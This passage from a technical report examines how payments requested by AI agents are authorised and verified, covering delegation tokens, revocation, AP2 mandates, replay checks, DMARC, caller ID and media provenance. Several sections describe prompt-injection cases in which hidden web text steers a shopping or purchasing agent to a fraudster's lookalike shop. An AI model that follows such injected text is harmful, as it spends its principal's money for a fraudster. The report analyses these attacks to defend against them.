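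AIP's spending limits, like the one in Dana's delegation token, don't cap total spending unless the manufacturer keeps a running total. The purchasing agent could hire three delivery agents and give each a €5,000 limit. Each token would satisfy the rule against widening, but together they would allow €15,000 in spending.

The limit on further delegations is also debatable. Bucci and colleagues argue that banning further delegation makes systems less secure. An agent that can't delegate might share its private key with a helper or relay the helper's requests as its own, and the record would then no longer show who did what. A maximum length can still stop a runaway chain, but it should allow for the help that an agent is likely to need.

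### When companies describe permissions differently

All these methods assume that the recipient can tell whether one permission is narrower than another. €400 is clearly less than €5,000, but permissions written in words are harder to compare.

Suppose the purchasing agent allows the delivery agent to "book transport for order 771". The haulier's system has no record of order 771, and the nearest permission it offers is "manage bookings". This would let the delivery agent collect the brackets, but also redirect every other delivery on the manufacturer's account. If the haulier treats the two permissions as equivalent, the agent gains authority that nobody in the chain gave it, even though every signature is valid. If the haulier refuses because the wording doesn't match, the brackets aren't collected.

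The two companies may also interpret a number differently. The manufacturer may intend the €400 limit to include tax and fuel surcharges, while the haulier compares it with the basic price. A booking with a basic price of €390 would then pass the check, but the final bill would be more than €400.

Zhou and Zhang argue that restrictions must keep their meaning when they pass from one system to another. The companies running those systems therefore need to agree on what the wording of a restriction permits, but Bucci and colleagues think it impractical for a company to understand the policies of firms it has no direct relationship with. They suggest that regular partners, such as the members of a supply chain, agree on common rules for dealing with one another and keep their own rules internally. For companies that don't regularly work together, the usual solution is a global standard, which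 takes much longer to negotiate.

Without an agreement, the haulier could create a special permission for one collection, at one address, for a total price including tax. This is more work than accepting the "manage bookings" permission, but the delivery agent could not redirect anything else.

### How quickly a cancellation takes effect

As with Dana's own delegation, a company can revoke an agent's authority by not renewing its short-lived tokens or by having recipients check each token's status. AIP relies on tokens that last less than an hour. It also lets operators publish a list of cancelled keys, but neither of its reference implementations makes recipients check the list.

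Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a simple estimate of the damage that a late cancellation allows:

actions after cancellation = v × (TTL + δ)

Here v is how often the agent acts, TTL is the lifetime of its token, and δ is how long the news of the cancellation takes to arrive.

Suppose Dana learns at 10:00 that hidden text has misled the purchasing agent, which is placing an order for up to €5,000 every six minutes. She cancels its authority at once, but the cancellation takes a minute to reach the server. In the worst case, the server renews the agent's token just before the cancellation arrives.

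| Method | Authority ends by | Orders after 10:00 | Most it could spend | Effect of a 30-minute server outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens | 11:01 | About 10 | About €50,000 | About half of all agents lose their authority |
| Five-minute tokens | 10:06 | About 1 | About €5,000 | Every agent loses its authority within five minutes |
| Status check on every order | 10:01 | 0 or 1 | €5,000 | Every order stops at once |

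The last column assumes that token expiry times are evenly spread and that recipients refuse any order they can't check. With faster cancellation, honest agents depend more on the server. For orders of €5,000, a status check seems worth the occasional interruption. An agent that only looks up delivery times could reasonably have a one-hour token.

A terminal without an internet connection at the haulier's depot can't check a token's status, so short-lived tokens suit it better. Or the agent could bring recent proof that its authority is still valid. Macaroons support a version of this, with restrictions that require a fresh statement from another service. If the depot accepts statements up to ten minutes old, it could still accept an agent for up to ten minutes after its authority ends.

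Expiry dates are useful even where recipients check whether a token has been cancelled. Bucci and colleagues note that once a token has expired, the service can delete the record of its cancellation, so the list of cancelled tokens doesn't grow forever.

### Work already under way

Cancelling a token prevents new requests but doesn't undo earlier ones. If the haulier accepted the booking at 9:55, the lorry may already be on its way when Dana cancels at 10:00. Zhou and Zhang warn that a delegated agent may keep working after the agent above it has changed its plan, and that a queued message may outlast its approval.

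The haulier can reduce this risk by checking the authority when it accepts the booking and again just before the lorry leaves. The manufacturer also needs to send an explicit instruction to stop, because a haulier that has already checked the token has no reason to check it again.

Retries are another difficulty. Suppose the haulier's confirmation gets lost, so the delivery agent doesn't know whether its booking succeeded. If it tries again, it may order two lorries. If Dana cancels the agent's authority before the retry, the second attempt will fail, but the agent might wrongly conclude that no lorry is coming. Someone has to ask the haulier what it booked.

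### An agent with two sources of authority

The delivery agent may also work for the manufacturer's warehouse, and use a scheduling agent at the haulier for both jobs:

```
Dana -> assistant -> purchasing agent --+

+--> delivery agent -> scheduling agent
Warehouse manager -> warehouse agent ---+
```

If the purchasing agent withdraws its delegation, the delivery agent should still be able to work for the warehouse. Liu and colleagues turn this into a rule. List every agent that has a path from a person with authority, remove the cancelled link and make the list again. The agents that have disappeared from the list are the ones that lose their authority:

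lost(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the whole network, e is the cancelled link, the backslash means "without", and reach means all the agents that have such a path. Both agents still have a path through the warehouse route, so nobody loses authority. If that route did not exist, both would lose it.

Simpler methods cancel too much or too little. One cancels the delivery agent and everything below it, which needlessly stops the warehouse's deliveries. Another cancels only agents within the manufacturer's own systems. If there were no warehouse route, this method would leave the haulier's scheduling agent with authority it should have lost.

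When several links are cancelled at once, their effects need to be checked together. Suppose the manufacturer withdraws both routes to the delivery agent. A program that checks each link separately will count the other route as still valid each time, so it won't remove the agent's authority. The delivery agent then keeps working with no valid route. On random networks in which many agents had several sources of authority, Liu and colleagues found that checking links separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

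The researchers also tested the rule on 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a tool for combining agents. In the 320 cancellations where an agent had another source of authority, VERA always preserved that authority, while cancelling everything below the link never did. Stopping at the company's boundary failed in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed that boundary. VERA was certain to score perfectly because its own rule defined the right answers. The test still shows how badly the alternatives can fail, but not how often they fail in practice, because the researchers designed the workflows.

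A dishonest operator could try to make the delivery agent look unauthorised by hiding the warehouse route. VERA therefore has each agent's operator sign a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted. The software rejected all 260 attempts to leave a delegation off the list. But it doesn't deliver cancellations to recipients, so the delays in the earlier example still apply.

The rule also assumes that either source of authority is enough. If company policy required both the purchasing department and the warehouse to agree, the delivery agent should stop if either withdraws. Even when one source is enough, it authorises only the work it was given for. After the purchasing agent withdraws, the delivery agent may still move the warehouse's pallets, but it has no authority to collect Dana's brackets. The haulier can enforce that limit only if each booking shows which source it relies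 on.

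## Signed approval of a single transaction

The credentials described so far give an agent standing authority to repeat a type of act until the credential expires, so Dana's assistant could pay the same €48,000 invoice twice and pass every check. Dana can instead approve one specific payment, with its payee, amount and purpose, and the payment system can accept that approval only once.

| | Standing authority | Approval of one transaction |
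|---|---|---|
| What Dana signs | "Pay approved suppliers, up to €50,000" | "Pay Harlow Castings €48,000 for this order" |
| When she signs | Before she knows which payments will come up | After the assistant has prepared the payment |
| What it helps to show | The assistant's authority covers the act | Dana wants the act now |
| What it costs her | Nothing further until it expires | A decision about every payment |

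As with delegation, an approval can't authorise a payment that company rules forbid Dana to make.

### Following a purchase through AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. Version 0.2 was the documented version on 20 November 2026, according to *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on batches of payments by agents.

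AP2 is designed for shopping, so suppose that Harlow Castings has an online shop and Dana's assistant wants to buy 400 pump housings there with a company card. Dana's approval takes the form of two signed "mandates". The Checkout Mandate tells the seller what she agreed to buy, and the Payment Mandate tells the payment companies how much to pay, to whom and from which card. If Dana is available to approve the purchase, AP2's *Flow Examples* gives roughly this sequence:

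1. The assistant fills a basket. Harlow's shop returns the items, prices and total, signed with Harlow's private key.
2. The assistant writes the contents of both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that everyone involved trusts to obtain Dana's consent.
3. The trusted surface shows Dana the purchase, confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs the mandates.
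4. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the service that supplies the card details. The provider checks the mandate and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to Harlow, which compares the mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
6. Harlow's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket.
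7. Harlow and its processor each return a signed receipt.

The assistant can run on an AI model, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary software with fixed rules for the trusted surface and all the checks.

With the field names from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the contents of Dana's Payment Mandate might look like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "NivW...",
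  "payee": {
    "name": "Harlow Castings",
    "website": "https://harlow.example"
  },
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 4800000, "currency": "EUR" },
  "payment_instrument": {
    "id": "card-1",
    "type": "card",
    "description": "Company card ending 4242"
  }
}
```

The first line gives the type of mandate, and the amount is in cents. The `transaction_id` is a hash of the basket that Harlow signed, and the Checkout Mandate contains the same hash. If someone replaces the pump housings with gift cards at the same price, the new basket will have a different hash and Harlow must reject the mandate. The payment companies can link the payment to the basket without learning what Dana bought. AP2 requires a type of signature that adds random data to the basket before hashing, to stop them from identifying the basket by hashing likely guesses.

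| Who checks | What they receive | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow | Checkout Mandate | The signature, and that the hash matches the latest basket |
| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | Payment Mandate | The signature, before releasing the payment token |
| Harlow's payment processor | Payment token, which can contain the Payment Mandate | That the token is for this basket |

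The signature on the mandates may not be Dana's own. AP2 lets the trusted surface sign with either the user's key or one belonging to the company behind the agent. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related standard for online shopping, offers the same choice. If the AI company signs, Harlow relies on that company's word that Dana agreed. According to AP2's *Implementation Considerations*, the trusted surface can also be part of the assistant's own app. One company could therefore build the assistant, show Dana the purchase and sign for her. A wallet from her bank would be a more independent check.

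Each receipt records whether the purchase succeeded and contains a hash of the corresponding mandate. In a dispute, an investigator can recalculate the hashes to confirm that the basket, the approval and the payment belong together. AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep these records or how they should settle disputes.

### Buying later, within preset limits

Suppose the pump housings are out of stock. Dana asks her assistant to order 400 when they are back in stock, for no more than €50,000, and goes on holiday. AP2 handles this with "open" mandates, which Dana approves in advance. They contain her limits and the assistant's public key. When the housings are available, the assistant signs "closed" mandates for the actual basket with its private key and presents both sets. Harlow and the payment companies check that the closed mandates fit within the open ones.

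Dana never sees the final basket, so her signature no longer approves one exact purchase. An open mandate is standing authority, though it can be much narrower than the delegation token described earlier. It can limit the sellers, items, quantities, cards, payment dates, amount of each payment and total budget. AP2 recommends that it expire as soon as the task allows. If Harlow isn't satisfied with the limits, it can return an error that brings Dana back to approve the final basket herself.

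AP2 is inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside that definition is "100.50", and the definition of the total budget doesn't mention cents. If Dana's software writes 5,000,000 to mean €50,000 in cents and the credential provider reads it as euros, her budget becomes €5 million.

### Visa, Mastercard and current use

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops recognise approved agents. Dana's assistant would sign its request to Harlow's website with its own key. Harlow, or a company that handles its web traffic, would then check the signature against Visa's registry, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The request can also carry payment data and indicate whether Dana already has an account with the shop. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol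 Specifications* describes further signatures for recognising the customer and for payment, but the core check shows only that an approved agent sent the request, which doesn't establish that Dana agreed to this basket.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which it introduced with Google in March 2026, is closer to AP2. The FIDO Alliance describes it as a record that links the customer's verified identity, her instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. The customer must complete a biometric check, such as a fingerprint scan, before the agent can buy anything. According to the Legal Context Protocol, a third-party site, the card issuer signs the link between the customer and her card, and the customer signs the limits on what the agent may do.

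| | Who signs | What they sign | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user or the AI company; also the agent if the user is away | The exact purchase, or limits followed by the exact purchase | Seller, credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent | Its request to the shop | The shop or a company that handles its web traffic |
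| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The card issuer and the customer | The customer's link to the card, and her instructions | Participants in the payment, none of whom sees the full record |

The three can work together. Visa's protocol could help Harlow decide whether to let the assistant into its shop, and a mandate could then show what Dana authorised.

It is unclear how many real purchases include such a mandate. Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). Verifiable Intent was still a draft, version 0.1, in the project description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent (VI)*. When Verifiable Intent launched, Mastercard planned to add it to its agent payment service within months, according to Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart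 of AI Payments*.

According to *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, October 2026), sellers, card issuers and networks did not routinely exchange information about what a customer had authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for exchanging this information and asked for comments. Visa and Mastercard were also working with the payments company Ant International to make their agent protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). Harlow therefore can't yet treat a missing mandate as a sign of fraud.

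### Using one approval twice

An approval for one purchase is useful only if nobody can reuse it. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, preventing prompt injection is currently infeasible, so the protocol treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. But the assistant's side is mainly responsible for preventing double spending. It must not present the same open mandate for a second basket until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. The designers suggest that ordinary code should guard the assistant's private key and enforce this rule. The payment companies are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping mandates.

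Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, simulated what could go wrong if nobody checked for reuse. The researchers, who work at eBay, compared a basic verifier, which checked only a mandate's signature and expiry time, with one that made two further checks:

- The mandate contains a signed hash of the task, the agent, the seller and the permitted action. The verifier calculates this hash again from the request it receives and rejects the request if the two differ.
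- The mandate also contains a nonce, which the verifier accepts only once, even if two copies arrive together.

In a test with a sample of 5,000, the basic verifier stopped none of the attacks, while the full version stopped all of them and rejected no legitimate requests. The researchers also tested each check separately.

| Checks in addition to signature and expiry | Same mandate sent again to the same seller | Mandate redirected to another seller or task |
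|---|---|---|
| None | Accepted | Accepted |
| Nonce only | Stopped | Accepted |
| Hash of task, agent, seller and action only | Accepted | Stopped |
| Both | Stopped | Stopped |

A nonce alone does not prevent redirection, because a thief may use a stolen mandate before the real assistant does, while the nonce is still unused.

At 10,000 transactions a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. Roughly 2.5 milliseconds of that was spent checking the signature, which any verifier has to do. The record of used nonces took up about 12 megabytes, but the test lasted only ten seconds. If memory use grew in proportion, the 60-second record in the proposed design would need about 72 megabytes, which is still very little.

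The perfect scores are unsurprising because the basic verifier had no defence against these attacks and the full one checked for exactly what the attacks changed. Lan and colleagues also studied AP2 when version 0.1 was current. Version 0.2 requires the seller to compare the mandate with its own basket, and it requires the Payment Mandate to name the payee. These changes should stop much of the redirection. The finding about repeated use is still relevant because rejecting overlapping mandates remains optional.

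Strict rejection is unhelpful when an honest assistant retries after a lost confirmation, because the assistant can't tell from a replay warning whether Harlow has been paid. Returning the result of the first attempt would be better.

### Two payments and one limit

A nonce doesn't help when two different payments compete for the same budget, because each has its own nonce. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that reserves the money first. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, the company behind the system, and the paper contains a design but no test results.

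Their system checks people and agents against the same record of who may do what in an organisation. In their example, the record lets a finance director approve payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver required above $25,000. It also lets her authorise a purchasing agent to spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month with approved vendors. The system consults the current record for every payment, so if the company cuts the agent's limit at noon, the agent can't use a credential from that morning to spend up to the old limit.

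A payment goes through these steps:

1. The system calculates a hash of the exact payment, including the payee, the destination account, the amount and the invoice.
2. It checks the payment against the organisation's record and current information about the payee.
3. It reserves the amount against the agent's limit.
4. If the payment is outside what the agent may do alone, such as one to a new payee or a changed bank account, a person with the necessary authority must approve the same hash.
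5. The system issues a credential for that payment only, which can be used once and lasts seconds or minutes.
6. Software connected to the bank calculates the hash again from the actual payment instruction, uses up the credential and sends the payment.

Now suppose Dana's assistant has a total limit of €50,000 for the day and submits two payments of €30,000 at the same moment. In a system that only checks the total already spent, both could pass:

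| Step | Payment A | Payment B | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds €0 spent | Finds €0 spent | €0 |
| 2 | €0 + €30,000 is within the limit, so it goes ahead | | €30,000 |
| 3 | | Still relies on the €0 it found earlier, so it goes ahead | €60,000 |

With reservations, the system handles the requests one at a time and applies this rule:

spent + reserved + new payment ≤ limit

For payment A, €0 + €0 + €30,000 is within the €50,000 limit, so the system reserves €30,000. For payment B, €0 + €30,000 + €30,000 comes to €60,000, so the system refuses it. The system must check and reserve in a single step, or it could check B before it has reserved the €30,000 for A and approve both.

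If the bank rejects payment A, the system can release the reserved €30,000 and the assistant can submit B again. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether A went through, the system should keep the reservation until someone finds out. Blackburn and colleagues require the system to ask the bank before retrying.

The system has no information about which payment matters more. A might be an invoice that can wait until next week, and B a bill due today. Dana could approve B under her own authority, which would leave the assistant's limit unchanged.

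All the assistant's spending of the company's money also has to count towards the same limit, whichever way it pays. Enforcing AP2's total budget requires a running total of what the assistant has spent. If the assistant can pay through two credential providers, each may see only the payments it handles, so unless they share a total, each could allow €30,000.

### A valid signature on the wrong deal

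Dana's signature shows that she approved what the trusted surface displayed, provided the surface displayed what it signed. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of prompt injection attacks on an AP2 shopping agent, concludes that the protocol doesn't guarantee the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, lists manipulating a mandate's contents as one of an attacker's goals.

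Suppose Dana asks her assistant to buy the pump housings from Harlow Castings. Hidden text on a web page directs the assistant to a fraudster's shop, which uses the same name but a slightly different web address. The assistant fills a basket there, and the trusted surface shows Dana "400 pump housings, Harlow Castings, €48,000". She approves because this matches what she expected.

| Check | Result |
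|---|---|
| Did the seller sign the basket? | Pass. The fraudster signed his own basket. |
| Did Dana approve the purchase? | Pass. She used her fingerprint. |
| Does the Checkout Mandate match the basket? | Pass. Nobody has changed it. |
| Does the Payment Mandate match the payee and the amount? | Pass. It names the fraudster's shop and €48,000. |
| Has anyone used this approval before? | Pass. This is the first time. |

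The fraudster also gets a signed record that Dana agreed to the purchase. If she disputes the purchase, the record will support his account of what she approved.

The trusted surface could have helped by showing the full web address and a warning that the company had never bought from this shop. The surface would have to get the purchase history from the company's own records, because the misled assistant might describe the shop as a regular supplier. The finance department's approved list offers stronger protection if it identifies suppliers by bank account or company number, because the fraudster would fail that check however convincing the summary was.

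The screen itself can also produce a misleading summary. If it shows €48,000 for one delivery but the order being signed repeats every month, Dana can't tell. Blackburn and colleagues want the person to approve the same hash that the bank's software later checks. This would expose a change made after her approval, but a hash doesn't show her what the order contains, so she still depends on the screen to display it accurately. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent an authorised person from being deceived about a payee or an invoice.

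Unclear instructions can lead to the wrong purchase even when no fraudster is involved. Before Dana leaves on holiday, she asks for "400 of the usual pump housings". The assistant lists two acceptable part numbers, PH-20 and PH-20B, and she approves them without remembering that PH-20B fits only an older pump. PH-20B comes back into stock first, and the assistant's order for it goes through because the seller, quantity and price are all within her limits.

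AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the assistant to repeat back what it thinks the user wants before she leaves. It also lets a seller require confirmation if the request is too vague. These steps might not help here, because the part numbers are precise and Dana has already approved them. The trusted surface would need to show which pumps each part fits, using the seller's catalogue rather than the assistant's description.

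## Signed email, caller identity and content labels

Few payment requests come with a mandate or delegation token. Most are ordinary emails or phone calls, and a few are voice or video messages. Each type has its own method for showing where a request came from.

### How mail servers check a sender

Every email has two sender addresses. The finance officer sees one beside Dana's name, and mail servers use the other, called the envelope sender. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two can differ for honest reasons, such as forwarding. But a fraudster can also put someone else's address in the visible field.

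Three checks make this harder. They rely on the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names, where Dana's company might publish these entries:

```
manufacturer.example
    "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all"
k1._domainkey.manufacturer.example
    "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIB..."
_dmarc.manufacturer.example
    "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@manufacturer.example"
```

1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) uses the first entry, a list of the servers that may send the company's mail. The receiving server looks up the domain in the envelope sender and checks that the delivering server is on its list.
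2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) uses the second entry, a public key. The company's mail server signs the body and some of the headers, including the visible sender, and the receiving server checks the signature.
3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) compares the domain that passed SPF or DKIM with the domain in the visible address. One match is enough. If neither matches, the third entry states what the company wants done with the message: "reject", "quarantine" (treat it as suspicious) or "none".

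The comparison matters because anyone can pass SPF and DKIM for a domain they own. If a fraudster sends an email from fraud.example but shows dana.ruiz@manufacturer.example as the sender, SPF and DKIM both pass for fraud.example. DMARC fails because the two domains don't match, and the officer's mail server will normally reject the message.

### Four emails from "Dana Ruiz"

A fraudster can avoid that failure by breaking into Dana's mailbox or by registering a domain that looks like the company's. Here the lookalike is manufactuer.example, with an "r" missing.

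| Who sends the email | SPF and DKIM | Domain in the visible address | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Pass for manufacturer.example | manufacturer.example | Pass |
| Her assistant, using her mailbox | Pass for manufacturer.example | manufacturer.example | Pass |
| A thief, using her mailbox | Pass for manufacturer.example | manufacturer.example | Pass |
| A fraudster with the lookalike domain | Pass for manufactuer.example | manufactuer.example | Pass |

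Messages from Dana, her assistant and the thief get identical results because the company's server signs whatever leaves her mailbox. Herr and Levine (2026) state in the current DMARC standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, that the checks validate only the domain, not the part of the address before the @ sign.

The lookalike email passes because the fraudster owns manufactuer.example. The standard does not cover lookalike domains or false display names, so the officer has to notice the missing letter. Software that flags a first message from an unfamiliar domain would be more dependable.

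The company could make the assistant's mail recognisable by giving it a separate address, such as dana@agents.manufacturer.example. Many companies don't separate people from agents in this way. According to *AI Identity*, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities.

By default, DMARC treats a subdomain as matching its parent domain, so anyone who controls the signing key for agents.manufacturer.example could send mail as dana.ruiz@manufacturer.example and pass. Herr and Levine describe this attack and suggest strict matching where it is a concern. The company can request strict matching by adding `adkim=s; aspf=s` to its DMARC record.

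Email also has an optional "Sender" field, which could name the assistant while the visible address still names Dana. DMARC ignores this field, partly because mail programs don't display it consistently. If DMARC accepted a match there, a fraudster could put his own domain in a field the officer might not see and keep Dana's address visible.

### How many domains enforce DMARC

Berezin, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, examined the million most popular domains in July 2026. Of these, 458,467 published a DMARC entry, but only 46.9% of those entries contained a request to quarantine or reject all failing mail. That is about 215,000 domains, just over a fifth of the list, although roughly a third of the million don't accept email. SPF is more common. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found it on 79.3% of the domains that accept email in a May 2023 list of popular domains.

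Large email providers have encouraged companies to publish a DMARC entry but not to enforce it. Google and Yahoo began requiring DMARC from senders of 5,000 or more emails a day in 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025, but all three accept a policy of "none". The most common entry in Berezin's data, found on 58,064 domains, contains only that policy, with no request for reports of failures.

Smaller organisations are no better protected, at least in one industry. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) found that 60% of 129 organisations had no enforced policy, so a fraudster could put their exact domains in the visible sender address without needing a lookalike.

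Domain owners have good reason to hesitate before adopting a DMARC policy of "reject", because legitimate mail also fails the checks. Forwarding can break SPF because the forwarder's server isn't on the original sender's list, and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the DKIM signature. Länge and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a policy of "none" with reporting turned on, fixing the problems found in the reports, and then moving to "reject".

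### Personal signatures

S/MIME lets Dana sign an email herself instead of leaving it to the company's server. Her mail program signs the message with her private key and attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority links the matching public key to her address. If her private key is on a smart card, a thief who has only her password can't produce her signature.

However, the certificate may prove little about who Dana is, because the cheapest kind confirms only that the applicant can read mail sent to the address. A thief with access to Dana's mailbox could apply for one, and so could the owner of manufactuer.example for an address there. An ordinary S/MIME signature also doesn't cover the subject line or the recipient, so the body of a signed payment request should name the supplier and the amount, not just say "Please pay the attached invoice today".

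Hardly anyone signs their email. *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022) examined 81.6 million emails at a large university and found signatures on 2.8%. Only 5.46% of the 37,089 users had ever used S/MIME or its rival, PGP. In a survey reported in *Secure Email* (2021), 64% of participants had never heard of S/MIME, and 28% saw the cost of a trustworthy certificate as an obstacle. *OIDC²* (2023) attributes the low use to the work of managing keys, since users have to protect a private key and copy it securely to every device they use.

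A company can do most of this work for its staff. *SoK* (2018), a review of email security, describes S/MIME's central certificate management as a good match for communication within companies and governments. Dana's company could therefore make signing routine even if the public never does. An unsigned email from Dana would then be a warning sign, though it would have been normal at the university in the study.

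The benefit depends on who can use the key.

| Where the keys are | Email from the assistant | Email from a thief with Dana's password |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's key is on a smart card that she must touch | Unsigned, unless Dana approves it | Unsigned |
| The mail service holds Dana's key and signs everything | Signed as Dana | Signed as Dana |
| Dana's key is on her card, and the assistant has its own key and address | Signed as the assistant | Unsigned, unless the thief persuades the assistant to send it |

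Separate keys are best, but a thief with access to Dana's mailbox can still write to the assistant as Dana and ask it to request the payment. The email that reaches the officer will then carry the assistant's genuine signature. The assistant's certificate also doesn't show its €50,000 limit.

### Caller ID

Suppose the officer works in the company's US office and receives a call that shows Dana's number, from someone who sounds like her. Voices are cheap to clone, and callers can also falsify the number. US phone companies must therefore use a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks, unless they have an exemption. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US communications regulator, describes how it works:

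1. The phone company that puts the call onto the network creates a signed token. It contains the caller's number and a grade, called an attestation level.
2. The token travels with the message that sets up the call, along with the location of the public key.
3. The officer's phone company checks the signature and can use the result when deciding whether to block or label the call.

| Attestation level | What the caller's phone company asserts |
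|---|---|
| A (full) | It originated the call, can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B (partial) | It originated the call and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad, or it can't meet the conditions for A or B |

The customer may be a whole company whose staff and software all use one main number. Level A shows only that the customer is allowed to use that number, not who is speaking. Calls through the company's phone system would get an A whether they came from Dana at her desk, her assistant, or an intruder who had broken into the system. A fraudster who rents a number in his own name could also get an A for that number, then use Dana's cloned voice and claim to be calling from a borrowed phone.

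Dana's real assistant might even get a lower level than the fraudster. If it calls through one provider using a number the company got from another, the provider handling the call may be unable to verify the company's link to the number and should normally give the call a B.

Some phone companies also award A-level attestations wrongly. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given them to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls described earlier, relying only on its customer's assurance about the numbers. A bankers' association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of well-known organisations and found that more than half had an A or B attestation. TNS, which publishes a regular report on robocalls, warned in February 2026 that confidence in A-level calls had fallen. The FCC proposed stricter rules in May.

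TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), based on calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use its software, reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share TransNexus had recorded. A-level calls made up 33.8% of the total. Robocalls (automated mass calls) accounted for 1.6% of A-level calls and 7.8% of C-level calls.

The levels are therefore useful for filtering calls in bulk. They help much less against a fraudster who makes one careful call to a finance officer, a call that would barely affect robocall statistics. Nearly half of calls arrive unsigned, often because part of the route uses older equipment, so the officer can't treat a missing signature as a sign of fraud.

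### Manifests for audio and video

If the request comes as a recording, the file may contain a manifest, a signed record of its origin and editing history. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. For a video of Dana made with an imaginary product called AvatarMaker, the manifest would contain roughly this:

```
Assertions
    Created         4 December 2026, 09:30 UTC
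    Source type     Generated by an AI model
    Content hash    5e0b...
Claim
    Software        AvatarMaker 4
    Assertions      Hashes of the entries above
Signature
    Signed by       AvatarMaker Ltd
```

The officer's software hashes the sound and pictures and compares the result with the content hash to detect any changes. It then checks the hashes of the assertions, the signature on the claim, and whether it trusts the authority that issued the signer's certificate. Editing software that supports the standard can record honest edits by adding a new manifest that refers to the old one.

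A valid manifest proves that the signer vouched for these statements about this exact file, but the statements could still be false. The signer is usually the maker of the software or camera rather than the person who used it, so a fraudster who makes a fake Dana with AvatarMaker gets a manifest just like the one on her approved video. An extension to the standard allows a named person or organisation to add a signature, which would let the manufacturer vouch for the video itself.

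Removing a manifest is easy. Many websites and messaging apps discard metadata when they compress the media they receive, and a screen recording starts without any. A file without its manifest looks like the many genuine recordings that never had one. An ordinary phone call cannot carry a manifest.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the sound or picture itself, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. A simple audio version shows the principle. Treat a recording as a long list of numbers, x, with a typical size of 1. The voice generator has a secret list of the same length, w, in which every entry is randomly +1 or −1. It adds a faint copy of this list to the recording:

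y = x + 0.01w

To look for the watermark, the detector multiplies each number in y by the matching entry in w and takes the average. Since w × w is always 1, this gives:

average(w × y) = average(w × x) + 0.01

The speech is unrelated to the secret list, so the positive and negative values of w × x mostly cancel out. Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 numbers a second contains 160,000 numbers, so the average that remains is typically about 1/√160,000 = 0.0025. The watermark adds 0.01, four times as much. Chance alone would produce a value that high only about three times in 100,000. Real systems often use neural networks to hide and find the pattern, and their designers try to make it survive compression and cropping.

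| | C2PA manifest | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Usually stored with the media in the file | In the sound or picture |
| Information | Detailed signed statements | Often just the fact that AI made it, or a short code |
| After compression or re-recording | Often lost | Often survives, though heavy editing can remove it |
| How someone could fake it | By stealing a trusted private key, or tricking its owner into signing | By learning the pattern or copying it from marked media |
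| Who can check it | Anyone with suitable software | Often only people with access to the generator's detector |

Watermarks and manifests work better together, because a watermark can contain a code that leads to a stored copy of the manifest, so software can recover the details after an app has discarded them. But a fraudster who runs a voice generator on his own computer can leave out both.

### Why "made with AI" is not enough

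Some executives now use authorised avatars, so an accurate AI label can appear on both honest and fraudulent videos.

| Video | Accurate label | Manufacturer's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, filmed in person | No AI | Yes, if the company signs its videos |
| An avatar that Dana approved | Made with AI | Yes, if the company signs its videos |
| A fake made with a commercial product | Made with AI | No |
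| A fake made with the fraudster's own software | Made with AI, but the fraudster leaves the label off | No |

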